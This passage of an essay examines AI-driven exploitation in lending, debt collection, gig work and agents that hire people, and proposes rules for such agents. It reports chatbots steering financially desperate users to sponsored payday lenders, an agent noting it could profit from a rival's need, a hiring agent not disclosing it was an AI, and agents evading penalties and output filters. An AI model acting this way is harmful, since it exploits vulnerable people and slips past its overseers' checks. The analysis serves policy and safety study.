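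The same example suggests why caps can have such different effects. A cap of $60 would save Bea and Carla $90 each if the lender was charging for need, and all three would still get their loans. A 36% annual cap would allow a fee of only $4.14, and none of them would get a loan. In principle, a cap slightly above the cost of lending to risky people removes the charge for desperation without denying anyone a loan. A regulator would need to know that cost and decide whether to include the cost of idle shops in it.

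Charging for risk is also open to criticism. Poor people default more often partly because they are poor, so the poorest borrowers pay the highest fees, which can themselves push someone into default. But a lender that charges Carla only what it costs to lend to her isn't exploiting her lack of other lenders. If it is unfair for her to bear that cost, a subsidy would help her more than a ban on charging it.

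Charging borrowers for their risk is hard to distinguish from charging them for their desperation, because the same facts predict both. A borrower who has missed a rent payment is more likely to default and more likely to accept any terms. Maximizing profit doesn't require a system to separate the two effects. A lender could separate them by predicting only repayment and setting the fee from that prediction and its own costs, without estimating how much a customer would tolerate. An auditor could check by comparing borrowers with the same predicted risk. If those who applied the day before their rent was due paid more, the price would depend on something other than risk.

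### Collecting the debt

A borrower who has fallen behind is in a weaker position than one still shopping for a loan, because she can't take her debt to another collector. Several experiments have tested the effects of automating debt collection.

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers collecting late payments on consumer loans. The AI callers collected substantially less. Handing the calls to humans after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers whom an AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. They were also more likely to miss later payments. The study dates from March 2025, so its AI callers were much less capable than current systems, and the gap may no longer exist.

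*Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* reports on a randomized experiment in the Netherlands in 2020, in which an algorithm was better than human collectors at choosing which borrowers to call. Its choices brought in more repayment with fewer calls. Notes that the collectors had typed about borrowers gave the algorithm useful information.

Fewer calls are a benefit to people who dread them. But a higher repayment rate doesn't show where the money came from. One borrower may pay because a call reminded her of a bill she had forgotten, and another because the call frightened her into skipping her rent. An algorithm that learns only from repayments counts both as successes, and it will send more calls to frightened people if that gets them to pay. To tell the cases apart, a lender would have to check on borrowers after they had paid.

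Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* reports on a study in 11 European countries that used scripted calls. Feeling less shame may make it easier for a borrower to ask for a payment plan. It may also make her more willing to reveal exactly how desperate she is to a system that could use the information against her.

### Chatbots that recommend the loan

Someone short of money may ask a chatbot for advice before contacting a lender. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how chatbots respond when the company running them has a sponsor. The user described serious financial trouble, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models promoted them at least 60% of the time. The instructions didn't force this result, since Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the lenders.

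*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with other models. Ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as a promotion, so a warning against these loans would also count. They read 30 replies and judged that this inflated the count by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, but even an error of 10% would leave the rate above 85%.

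The loan result is more worrying when compared with how the models handled flights. Wu and colleagues had them choose between recommending a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost about twice as much. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of well-off users and 49% of poorer ones. In Maier and colleagues' version, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended it 10% to 15% of the time to a user with $500, and about 90% of the time to a user with $200,000. Many models therefore take some account of what a person can afford, but they still sent people in financial trouble to a payday lender, perhaps because a loan looks like help.

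An easy defence also worked for flights. Asking first for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% across the open-weight models. Maier and colleagues doubt that this would protect the borrower, who can't shop around. But they didn't test it, and a table that included a credit union or a payment plan with the landlord might help her a good deal.

The lenders in these tests were real companies, but the researchers made up the sponsorship deals. Actual chatbot advertising has so far been more open. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* describes OpenAI's proposed ads as separate, labelled blocks that do not change the answer. But OpenAI also planned to match ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats. If it accepted lenders' ads and matched them this way, a user who mentioned an unpaid bill could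 see a loan ad when she was least able to turn it down.

### Two legal rules

Suppose an AI system works out that Bea would pay up to $150 for the loan and charges her $140, which is about 1,217% a year and $103 more than the fee that covers the lender's costs. The system tells her all this plainly. She thinks about it overnight, takes the loan, repays on time and ends up $10 better off than if she had refused. German contract law and the European Union's AI Act both forbid exploiting people in a weak position, but they treat her case very differently.

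Section 138(2) of the German Civil Code makes a contract void if one party exploits the other's predicament, inexperience, lack of judgement or considerable weakness of will to gain an advantage strikingly disproportionate to what they give in return. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of the person in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

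| Element | Section 138(2) | Article 5(1)(b) | Bea's loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak position | Predicament, inexperience, lack of judgement or weakness of will | Age, disability, or social or economic situation | Probably meets both |
| Use of that position | Exploitation by the other party | Exploitation by an AI system | Meets both if the fee was based on her need |
| Terms | Strikingly disproportionate | No requirement | Meets section 138(2) |
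| Effect on her choice | No requirement | Material distortion | Fails Article 5(1)(b) |
| Effect on her welfare | No requirement | Significant harm, actual or likely | Fails Article 5(1)(b) |

Under the German rule, the lender could not defend the loan by showing that Bea understood the terms or gained from them, because what matters is the price. For instalment loans, German courts have generally treated a rate as strikingly disproportionate if it is double the market rate or 12 percentage points above it. If comparable loans cost 10% a year, a rate of 20% would be enough. Bea would still have to return the $300 at the end of the two weeks, but she would owe no fee.

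The section also applies when the advantage goes to a third party, so it covers someone who exploits a borrower on a principal's behalf. Exploitation is harder to prove, because the lender must have knowingly used Bea's weakness, and it could say that nobody there knew anything about her. Courts can get around this problem with the more general rule in section 138(1), under which they usually presume that a commercial lender acted reprehensibly if it charged a consumer a strikingly disproportionate rate.

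The rule's weakness is the long-standing problem of deciding which market to use as the benchmark. Even Carla's $56 fee is wildly disproportionate compared with the price of an ordinary bank loan, although it only covers the cost of lending to her. If a court voided her loan, it would be imposing something like the Illinois cap one contract at a time, and lenders would turn people like her away. Her fee looks normal compared with those on other loans to people like her, but Bea's $140 fee would too if every lender used the same kind of algorithm.

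The AI Act doesn't prohibit Bea's loan, for two reasons. First, nothing materially distorted her choice. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices interpret material distortion as seriously impairing someone's ability to make an informed choice, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Second, the loan didn't harm her compared with having no loan. The article contains no standard of fair terms, so it gives no way to measure the $103 more that she arguably paid than she would have for a fair loan.

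The guidelines do cover cases close to hers. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as an economic situation, and the examples include an algorithm that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in serious financial difficulty. Under the guidelines, lenders may still use a customer's economic situation as an input if they comply with other laws and the system is designed to protect and benefit vulnerable people. The guidelines aren't binding. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover have been possible since August 2025, but no authority appears to have fined a lender under the article.

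A first-time borrower who expects to pay one fee and ends up paying five has a better case than Bea, because she misjudged what she would pay and $225 may be a serious loss to her. If a lender's system targeted her because new customers misjudge how often they will borrow again, her inexperience would itself count as a weakness under the German rule. The AI Act doesn't list inexperience, so she would have to show that the system exploited her poverty.

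Other European law may apply to Bea's fee. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from November 2026, requires member states to prevent excessive rates through measures such as caps. It also requires lenders to tell consumers when automated processing of their personal data has produced a personalized offer. That notice wouldn't have helped Bea, who already knew what she was paying and had no other lender. A cap would have helped her if it was high enough that the lender still offered her the loan.

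## Gig platforms and AI agents that hire people

A ride-hailing platform can record how the same driver responds to hundreds of offers, and it also decides which offers she gets, whereas a lender may have only one application from which to judge how badly someone needs a loan. The platform is therefore well placed to pay less to drivers who have fewer alternatives, though it is harder to establish whether any platform does this than many critics suggest.

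### From dispatch to offer

When a passenger requests a trip, Uber's software quotes a fare and offers the trip to a driver, who sees what she would earn and can accept or decline. In Britain, the fare used to depend on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, most recently 25%. In early 2023 the company introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that both amounts depend on the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers can't see the fare for a trip, and Uber forbids them to ask the passenger.

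Which driver gets each trip can affect pay as much as the price does, because drivers earn nothing while they wait. Suppose two drivers each get £10 for every half-hour trip, but one waits ten minutes between trips and the other waits thirty. The first makes £15 an hour and the second makes £10, even though comparing their offers would show no difference.

Bonuses complicate pay further. Californian drivers told Dubal (2023, *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*) that Uber gives them different "surge" rates for busy areas at the same moment. Only some drivers get "quests", which might pay an extra $50 to $200 for completing 100 rides in a week. In *The House Always Wins*, Dubal describes a driver named Domingo who was one ride away from a $100 bonus. A $3 trip was then worth $103 to him, so he had reason to take almost any ride. Drivers also say that Uber sends them fewer rides as they get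 close to the target, but they can't see enough of the system to prove it.

Uber holds a lot of data about each driver, including how often they turn down offers. When British drivers requested their records under data-protection law, the company typically sent each of them 40 to 45 files. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors in early 2024 that the focus was on offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", using drivers' preferences and behaviour. That could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, but it could also mean sending low-paying trips to drivers who never refuse them.

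### Is this a new kind of exploitation?

Dubal, a law professor, calls such pay "algorithmic wage discrimination". She defines it as paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas and detailed data on things like location, behaviour, supply and demand. The definition covers how platforms assign jobs as well as how they price them, and it applies whether or not a worker's need affects her wage.

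Dubal's several years of fieldwork among Uber and Lyft drivers in California provide good evidence of what the work is like. Many drivers compared it to gambling, and one said, "You've got it figured out, and then it all changes." The fieldwork is weaker evidence about the pay formula, which the drivers couldn't see, and Dubal writes only that firms "perhaps" pay as little as workers will accept.

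In *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, Daniel Susser asks whether platforms have invented a new kind of exploitation. He defines wrongful exploitation as taking advantage of someone in an unfair or degrading way, and he distinguishes unfair terms from an unfair process. A driver who can't find out how Uber calculates her pay is at a disadvantage in the process, even if the amount is fair. Susser suspects that the terms are often unfair too, because platforms charge high fees and leave drivers to pay for their own cars and insurance. He thinks platforms exploit people who depend on the income and lack other jobs, but may not exploit someone who drives for a little extra cash.

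Susser considers gig work mostly an old form of exploitation on a larger scale. Some employers have always underpaid people who needed work. Platforms can do this to millions of workers around the world, avoid employment law by calling them contractors, and leave them unpaid between jobs. His examples of new forms of exploitation come mainly from other areas, such as personalized pricing, where software lets a seller find weaknesses in shoppers that it couldn't detect before.

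That division seems to put wages in the wrong category. A factory foreman in 1950 knew his workers were poor, but he didn't know the lowest wage each would accept that evening. If a platform uses that information to set pay, the practice is as new as personalized pricing.

Susser also points out that platforms can create the weakness they profit from. Uber used investors' money to undercut its competitors, so some drivers may lack alternatives because Uber put those competitors out of business. Comparing the drivers' pay with having no job would then be misleading, as it is for the woman whose old employer closed because of the hiring platform.

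### Uber drivers' pay before and after dynamic pricing

The most detailed measurements come from Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers, and with 258 British drivers who volunteered records they had obtained from Uber. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 and come from Uber's own systems, which makes them much better evidence than drivers' memories or screenshots.

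| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting time spent waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but do not subtract what drivers spend on fuel, insurance and repairs.

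Drivers' average pay fell by 14% per hour available for work, but by only 3% per hour spent carrying passengers or driving to collect them. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits. The figures imply that drivers were busy for about 60% of their time before the change and 53% after it. Drivers blamed an influx of new recruits, who cost Uber very little because it doesn't pay anyone to wait. Having more drivers waiting also weakens each driver's position, since she knows that somebody nearby will take any trip she refuses.

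Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to take a larger share of expensive fares, and drivers made less per minute on those trips. After paying the driver, Uber had an average of £11.70 left for each hour of driving, up from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022. Some of that money covers Uber's other costs, and the earlier period included the worst of the pandemic.

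Binns and colleagues also argue that pay became much harder to predict. They trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each trip, and tested them on later years. A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023.

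This result is less convincing than it looks. In the same tests, a model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 for 2023 and 0.83 for 2024, which would be surprising if pay had stopped following the old patterns. The −54 may owe more to a problem with that particular model than to Uber's pricing. By 2024, a model trained on the previous year's data did well again, scoring 0.89. The drivers' simpler complaint, that they can no longer work out their pay from time and distance, doesn't depend on these models.

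Binns and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the study. Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to volunteer their data. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed over the period, so the study can't show how much of the fall in pay was due to dynamic pricing.

Uber rejected the findings, saying that it did not recognize the figures and that some claims were "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It said that drivers see what they could earn before they accept a trip, and that its average share over a week had been stable for several years. The last point is compatible with the study, because a mean can differ from a median. If three fares are equal and Uber keeps 29% of two and 17% of the third, its mean share is 25% and its median share is 29%.

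Seeing the pay in advance helps make a driver's consent valid, but it doesn't make the pay fair. One driver said that when he challenged Uber about its share, the company told him he had seen the price and taken it. Another said drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing because they had no other option.

### The "desperation score"

In January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claiming to be a software engineer at a food-delivery company wrote that the company gave each driver a "desperation score". He said that if a driver usually logged on at 10 p.m. and instantly accepted every $3 order, the app would label him desperate and stop showing him well-paid orders, because there was no point in paying $15 to somebody who would do the job for $6. The post, which matched what many critics had long suspected, got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it got more than 36 million views on X.

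The supporting evidence turned out to be fake. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how its reporter contacted the Reddit poster, who sent a photo of an Uber Eats staff badge and an 18-page technical paper. Google's Gemini detected a watermark showing that Google's AI had generated or edited the badge. The paper initially fooled the reporter, but a former ride-hailing engineer found mistakes in it. The paper also included a proposal to listen for crying through drivers' phones. When the reporter asked for a name, the poster ended the conversation.

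Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied doing anything the post described. DoorDash's chief executive said he would fire anyone who tolerated such a score (Pringle, 2026, *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim*).

The story was easy to believe because it describes what a pure profit maximizer would do with a record of accepted offers. That is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that any company has done it. The hoax doesn't clear the industry either, since a forged document can't show whether the practice exists.

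The evidence is thin. WFDD (2023) reported that two brothers who drive for Uber sat in the same room with their apps open and found that the company offered one of them slightly more for nearly identical jobs. This shows that offers can differ between drivers, but not why. Random price testing would produce the same result. In 2021, Uber told Worker Info Exchange that suggestions of variable pricing based on user profiling were "completely unfounded and factually incorrect", but that was more than a year before it introduced dynamic pricing in Britain.

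One result from Binns and colleagues counts slightly against a desperation penalty, meaning lower pay for drivers who accept everything. Drivers whose pay held up after the change had slightly higher acceptance rates than those whose pay fell, whereas a penalty should have hurt the drivers who accept everything most. The higher acceptance rates may also have another explanation, which is that Uber sent those drivers better trips.

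A proper test would compare what a platform offers different drivers for the same trip at the same moment, and check whether the offers depend on how often each driver has turned down earlier ones. The platforms have the data for this. Outsiders would need records from many drivers, including the offers they refused.

### Why people take the work

Many drivers like this work, or at least prefer it to their other options. Dubal found that they were often trying to escape fixed shifts. In Britain, the Trades Union Congress has called for a ban on dynamic pricing and published testimony from workers who described their pay as "waiting for the jackpot". According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber responded that drivers choose the company for its flexibility.

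Platforms are also open to people whom other employers might turn away, since signing up doesn't usually require an interview or a work history. Dubal cites figures showing that about 90% of ride-hailing drivers in New York City are immigrants. Defenders can say that the platforms provide work for people who might otherwise have none. That can be true even if critics are also right that people with few other options are the easiest to underpay.

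Gig platforms can pay people less because they need flexible hours. A parent who can work only between school runs may accept less than a driver who could take a regular shift, because the app's flexibility is worth more to her. A system that sets pay by predicting what each person will accept would pay her less, even if it had no data showing that she has children.

Dubal also doubts that workers must give up employee protections to have flexible hours. When the platform Bring Your Package hired its contractors as employees, they kept the flexibility they wanted and the firm was no less efficient. This is only one company, but it shows that employees can have flexible hours.

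### When an AI agent does the hiring

A worker on RentAHuman, the marketplace for errands like the $7 one, may not know whether her client is a person, whereas Uber drivers at least know which company they are dealing with. RentAHuman says it has more than 787,000 profiles. Whoever posts a job specifies what proof of completion is required, then chooses a worker or lets an AI agent choose. Payment stays in escrow until the poster approves the proof.

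Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings that were publicly visible on February 20, 2026, in the same month the site launched. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing and a maximum of 7,815. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third paid less than $10.

Because the poster names one price for everybody, this pay isn't personalized. But an agent can still learn from the response. If a $25 errand attracts 29 applicants and the agent needs one, it has good reason to try $15 next time. The listings don't show whether any agent has done this. (Some listings wanted hundreds of workers, so 29 applications didn't always mean 29 people competing for one job.)

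Applicants had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. Of the 303 listings, 99 came through connections that let software post jobs directly, but the site's data labeled the poster "human" in 300 listings, including all 99. People can use those connections too, so AI agents may have posted fewer than a third of the jobs. A worker who is mistaken about the client in this way has usually still given valid consent, but she doesn't know whether a person will ever read her complaint.

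The advertised price also leaves out what a worker has to do to get paid. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected 981 listings on May 31, all but one from RentAHuman. Two people independently read every listing and recorded what it asked for, and a third settled their disagreements. Of the 779 listings that offered an actual task, 37.1% asked for photos, 30.9% for proof of identity and 26.6% for video. About a quarter required workers to use or verify an account on another service, and 19.4% involved repeated checks.

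Having to provide proof can lower the real wage considerably. If a $25 job takes an hour and the filming and uploading take another half-hour, it pays $16.67 an hour. If the poster rejects the proof one time in five, the average payment falls to $20 per job. A worker without other offers can't avoid posters who do this and has to take the risk. YeckehZaare couldn't measure how much extra effort the proof required, partly because taking the photo is sometimes the whole job.

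By May, 72 of the listings carried a label linking the poster to an AI agent or bot. Three-quarters of these asked for physical work, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3% of the listings labelled human. But YeckehZaare chose this comparison after looking at the data, and all 72 listings were posted under only 20 names. Much of the gap also came from research fieldwork, which made up a large share of the agents' jobs. The comparison is worth repeating with new data, but it doesn't yet show that AI agents are more demanding employers.

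Andon Labs, which runs Vending-Bench, has let AI agents hire people for real businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that when the company's café needed a barista, the agent in charge posted the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. At the company's San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Luna's interviews lasted 5 to 15 minutes, that it did most of the talking, and that it offered the job to half the candidates. Luna didn't begin by explaining that it was an AI.

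Luna also supervised the staff through security cameras. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna tightened the rules on phones after it saw a worker using one during a slow hour. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their wages. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means the trial can't show what Luna would have paid them if it had been free to decide.

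Willison (2026) reports that another agent, at the company's Stockholm café, ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove, and that the baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" for its strangest purchases. Workers can laugh at a bad manager more easily when it doesn't control their wages. A courier who gets $7 only if an agent approves her photo would have to be more careful about mocking it.

### Rules on platform pay

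Much of the law on platform work concerns who counts as an employee and which hours count as work. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers are workers and that their working time includes time spent logged in and waiting for a trip. Binns and colleagues say that Uber still pays only for trips and the drive to each pick-up.

California's Proposition 22 guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage, but only while they are on a job. If a driver was busy 53% of the time, as the British figures imply, the guarantee would be worth only about 64% of the minimum wage for each hour she was available. She would have to be busy 83% of the time to reach the minimum wage, before car expenses.

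The European Union's Platform Work Directive goes further, and member states had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. If the facts show that a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also regulates the software that manages platform workers, including the genuinely self-employed. Platforms must tell them about automated systems that affect their pay and explain how their personal data and behaviour influence the results.

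The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, so listening for crying, as the forged paper proposed, would be illegal. A score based only on which offers a driver accepted might still be legal, but the platform would have to disclose it.

It is less clear how the directive applies to RentAHuman. The directive covers platforms that use automated systems to organize people's work, but not sites that only advertise jobs. If a customer's own AI agent picks the worker and checks the proof, the site can argue that it only advertises jobs. The agent may also fall outside the directive because it belongs to a customer, not a platform.

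The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, put a proposed convention on platform work on the agenda of its June 2026 conference. Conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, so adopting one doesn't by itself change what platforms may pay.

Dubal wrote in 2023 that US employment law did not prohibit algorithmic wage discrimination as long as it didn't violate minimum-wage or discrimination laws. Those laws offer little protection to workers classified as independent contractors. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-75 requires ride-hailing platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip. In 2025, Colorado legislators proposed a ban on using surveillance data to set individual wages.

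Dubal doubts that disclosure will help much, because the formulas keep changing and drivers have little power to bargain over them. She proposes an outright ban on algorithmic wage discrimination that workers could not waive. A platform could then no longer defend such pay by saying that drivers had agreed to it.

Some people would lose work under the ban, but mostly those with better alternatives. In the earlier example of an agent hiring for errands, the workers with the worst alternatives got $15 under personalized pay and $22.50 under a single wage. The people who lost work under the single wage were those who would have turned down $22.50 because they had something better to do. This is a considerable advantage over a tight interest-rate cap, which tends to cut off the riskiest borrowers. But the single wage could still be very low if nearly everyone in the area was desperate, so workers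 might need a minimum wage as well.

A platform could also get around a ban that covered only prices by paying everybody the same rate per mile and sending the best trips to the drivers most likely to refuse worse ones.

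## Writing the rule for an AI agent

A rule for the $7 errand has to settle when the agent must take care, which terms it may offer, how it treats the woman while she decides, and what it does if it can't offer acceptable terms. One version would read:

1. The rule applies if the worker's outside option is poor and the agent knows this or should know it (the trigger).
2. Pay and conditions may depend on the task and on what it costs the worker to do it, but not on how little she would accept (the test of terms).
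3. The agent tells her who is hiring her and what she will really earn, gives her time to think, lets her leave, and gives her a way to reach a human (the procedure).
4. If an offer fails the test, the agent improves it. If its instructions don't allow that, it asks a person at the firm instead of making the offer (the response).

Much of this already exists. The German rule on exploitative contracts depends on both one party's weak position and the contract's terms, and ethics committees provide outside review.

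### When the rule applies

An AI agent with a rule against every unfair deal would flag nearly every transaction. In *Are we all exploiters?*, Ferguson (2020) uses his bus fare as an example. The ticket costs $5 every day, but the most he would pay changes with the weather and with whether he has a class to teach. If a fair price must divide the gains between buyer and seller in a set way, the fare is usually unfair to one of them.

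Ferguson's condition, that an exploiter believes or ought to believe his gain wrongs the other party, narrows the rule. He rejects stricter conditions. Requiring an intention to gain unfairly would excuse a company that opens a shop for strategic reasons and merely foresees that it can underpay the staff. Requiring knowledge would excuse a seller who thinks odd-numbered prices are unfair on Tuesdays and charges $151 for an apple on a Tuesday. The seller is right that the sale is unfair, but his reason is too bad for his belief to count as knowledge. Even requiring a belief that the terms are unfair is too strict, since an exploiter might think he is wronging the other party for some reason other than unfairness.

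So the rule should apply even when an agent isn't aiming for low pay and doesn't have the correct theory of fairness. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that its rival badly needed stock and that it could profit from this, that was enough. But a trigger based only on such notes would favour models that don't write them, so the rule also covers what the agent should know. A message saying that the rent is due tomorrow would count, as would an internal estimate that this worker will accept far less than others.

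Ferguson thinks that people who keep themselves ignorant to escape blame are usually negligent. The test of terms, which requires a firm to keep information about need out of its pricing, doesn't conflict with this view, because the firm's reason for staying ignorant matters. A firm that pays everyone $22.50 doesn't save money by not knowing who is desperate, but one that pays everyone $7 and avoids asking how they live may be trying to avoid an awkward answer.

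A poor outside option is a better trigger for the rule than a person's vulnerability. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an article on the ethics of humanlike AI, argues that all people are vulnerable because everyone depends on others. If so, a rule for vulnerable people would cover every deal. A poor outside option is a narrower trigger because it depends on the offer. A surgeon whose car breaks down in a snowstorm has a poor outside option when she needs a tow, though she has a good one when she looks for work.

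### Whether the machine is the exploiter

Whether a language model has beliefs is an open question, and it is also hard to see what an agent gains when it gets a package delivered for $7.

Ehring (2025) distinguishes objective from subjective benefit in *Must Exploiters Objectively Benefit from Exploitation?*. A deal benefits someone objectively if it promotes their real interests, and subjectively if it helps satisfy a goal or desire they have. Ehring denies that exploiters must benefit objectively. If he is right, and if an agent's objective counts as a goal, an agent could exploit someone without having any interests of its own. It is also unsettled whether a score to maximize is a goal in this sense.

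The firm is an easier case. It gets the money, and it orders the agent to pay as little as possible, which is worse than merely foreseeing low pay, as Ferguson's company did. But gaining from the deal doesn't by itself make someone an exploiter. The person who receives the package, for example, may benefit from cheap delivery without having any say in the wage.

A rule about conduct can leave these questions open, because an inspector can check whether pay varied with need without deciding what the software believed. Beliefs can also mislead. In one case, a buyer mistakes a hungry man for a millionaire and underpays him for his coat. In Vrousalis's fuller version, the hungry man also thinks the buyer is the needier of the two. Both could then reasonably conclude that the hungry man is the exploiter.

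Beliefs matter again when a court or regulator has to decide whom to blame. A firm that tested its agent carefully is less blameworthy than one that didn't test it at all. The woman has the same claim to the missing pay either way, because on Ferguson's account an unfair gain wrongs her even if nobody is to blame for it.

### Pay that ignores the outside option

The test of terms applies Locke's rule about the captain's anchor to wages. Bus fare may affect the pay because it is a cost of doing the job, but the fact that a worker's rent is due tomorrow must not.

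In the $40 errand, the test leaves the agent with its single offer of $22.50, so the woman who would take $6 gains $16.50. The 42% of workers who would not accept $22.50 go unhired. They lose nothing compared with what a perfectly informed agent would have given them, since it would have paid them only the least they would accept. But an agent that could only sort workers into the three groups described earlier would have given those in the top group an average gain of $2.81 per offer, which they lose under the test.

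The firm bears most of the cost. It makes an average of $10.21 per offer under the test, compared with $20 if it could pay each worker her exact minimum.

Unlike an even split, this test gives the firm no reason to understate what the errand is worth, because $22.50 is already the most profitable single offer. If the firm claimed the errand was worth $20, the agent would offer $12.50. Fewer than half as many people would accept, and the firm's average gain would fall to $6.88.

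Turning the test's result into a fixed minimum does harm. Suppose another errand is worth only $20 to the firm. With a floor of $22.50, the firm makes no offer, and the woman who would have worked for $6 misses a gain of up to $14. If the agent instead recalculates its single offer, it offers $12.50 and she gains $6.50. The needs-based floor of $18 would also allow a deal, with a gain of $12 for her and $2 for the firm.

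Treating everyone alike doesn't make a wage fair, however. If the agent advertises only in a district where everyone would accept $15, it could offer them all $15 for the $40 errand. The rule therefore has to specify the population the agent uses to estimate its offer, such as everyone in the city who could do the errand, rather than let the agent choose.

Haggling is harder to write a rule for. Suppose a worker with a good alternative refuses $22.50 and asks for $25. If the rule lets the agent agree, it can start everybody at $7 and raise the offer only for people who refuse, so the woman with no other work gets $7 again. If the rule forbids it, the agent loses a willing worker and the worker loses a job. One compromise is to allow a raise only if everyone who does the same errand that day gets it too. Raises would then be expensive and probably rare, but the agent could no longer use refusals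 to sort people by need.

### Disclosure, time and a way out

A good procedure can't replace the test of terms. Bea understood her $140 fee and slept on it, but she had no other lender. Ferguson's argument about consent would let a designer stop at the procedure, but the woman can't get better terms by withholding her consent.

Most people know less than Bea did, so before the woman accepts, she should know that an AI agent is making the offer, which firm it works for, how much of the pay she will have left after the bus fare, and who decides whether her proof of delivery is good enough. The offer should stay open overnight unless the errand itself is urgent. If she stops halfway, the firm should pay her for the time she has worked. Refusing shouldn't affect the offers she gets next week, because otherwise she will learn to accept bad ones.

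She and the agent may each also need a human to appeal to. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), borrows from management theory the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about whether they are right. The paper argues that current models comply with anything that doesn't trigger a hard violation, and that agents should learn to question a request that is technically safe but doubtful in context, or ask a human to check it. The $7 errand is a good example of such a request, since it involves no fraud, threat or injury.

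A large gap in authority can keep junior staff from voicing concerns, as has happened in aviation and medicine. A courier whose next job depends on the agent is in a similar position, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the terms are good.

Human reviewers can check only a limited number of offers. An agent that makes one offer a minute makes 1,440 a day. If it refers 1% of them and each takes ten minutes to check, one reviewer can finish in under two and a half hours. If it refers 30%, the firm needs nine full-time reviewers, who may start approving offers without reading them. It seems better for the agent to refer only offers that fail the test and that it can't fix itself.

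In those cases, the agent should tell the firm why the job is unfilled. The firm can then raise a $7 limit on an errand worth $40, or a reviewer can approve $7 if the errand is worth only $8. In an emergency, the agent should help at the ordinary price and leave any argument about payment until later.

### A constraint or a penalty

A designer can forbid offers that fail the test, or subtract a penalty from the agent's score each time it makes such an offer. If the penalty is fixed, the agent will still make the offer when the gain is large enough. For example, a $20 penalty stops the agent from saving $16.50 by paying the woman $6 instead of $22.50. It doesn't stop the agent from saving $26.50 on a $60 errand, where the single offer would be $32.50.

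A penalty that grows with the underpayment works better. If the agent loses $2 for every dollar it pays below $22.50, cutting the wage below that level never raises its score, so it sets pay as it would under a ban. But this assumes that the firm detects every underpayment. If monitoring catches one case in four, the expected loss is 50 cents for each dollar saved, so the agent cuts the wage again.

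A ban also depends on detection. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) describes a filter for a related problem, users asking an agent to help them manipulate someone. The filter checks what the model has written, blocks risky text and redirects the model toward something safer. It reduced the harmful help that the study's judge identified. A similar filter could check job offers, but it should replace a blocked offer with a standard price instead of asking the agent to try again. If the filter misses one bad offer in ten, an agent that can make ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

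Limiting the information the pricing system receives is probably the most reliable constraint. If one program sets the pay using only the distance, the hours and the usual rate, and another program talks to the worker, she can mention her rent without lowering her wage. Penalties are more useful for matters of degree, such as how much proof the agent requires.

### Ways around the rule

An agent under pressure to save money will tend to find whatever the rule doesn't cover, whether the rule is a ban or a penalty. Under a penalty, the agent can also break the rule whenever doing so saves more than the penalty costs.

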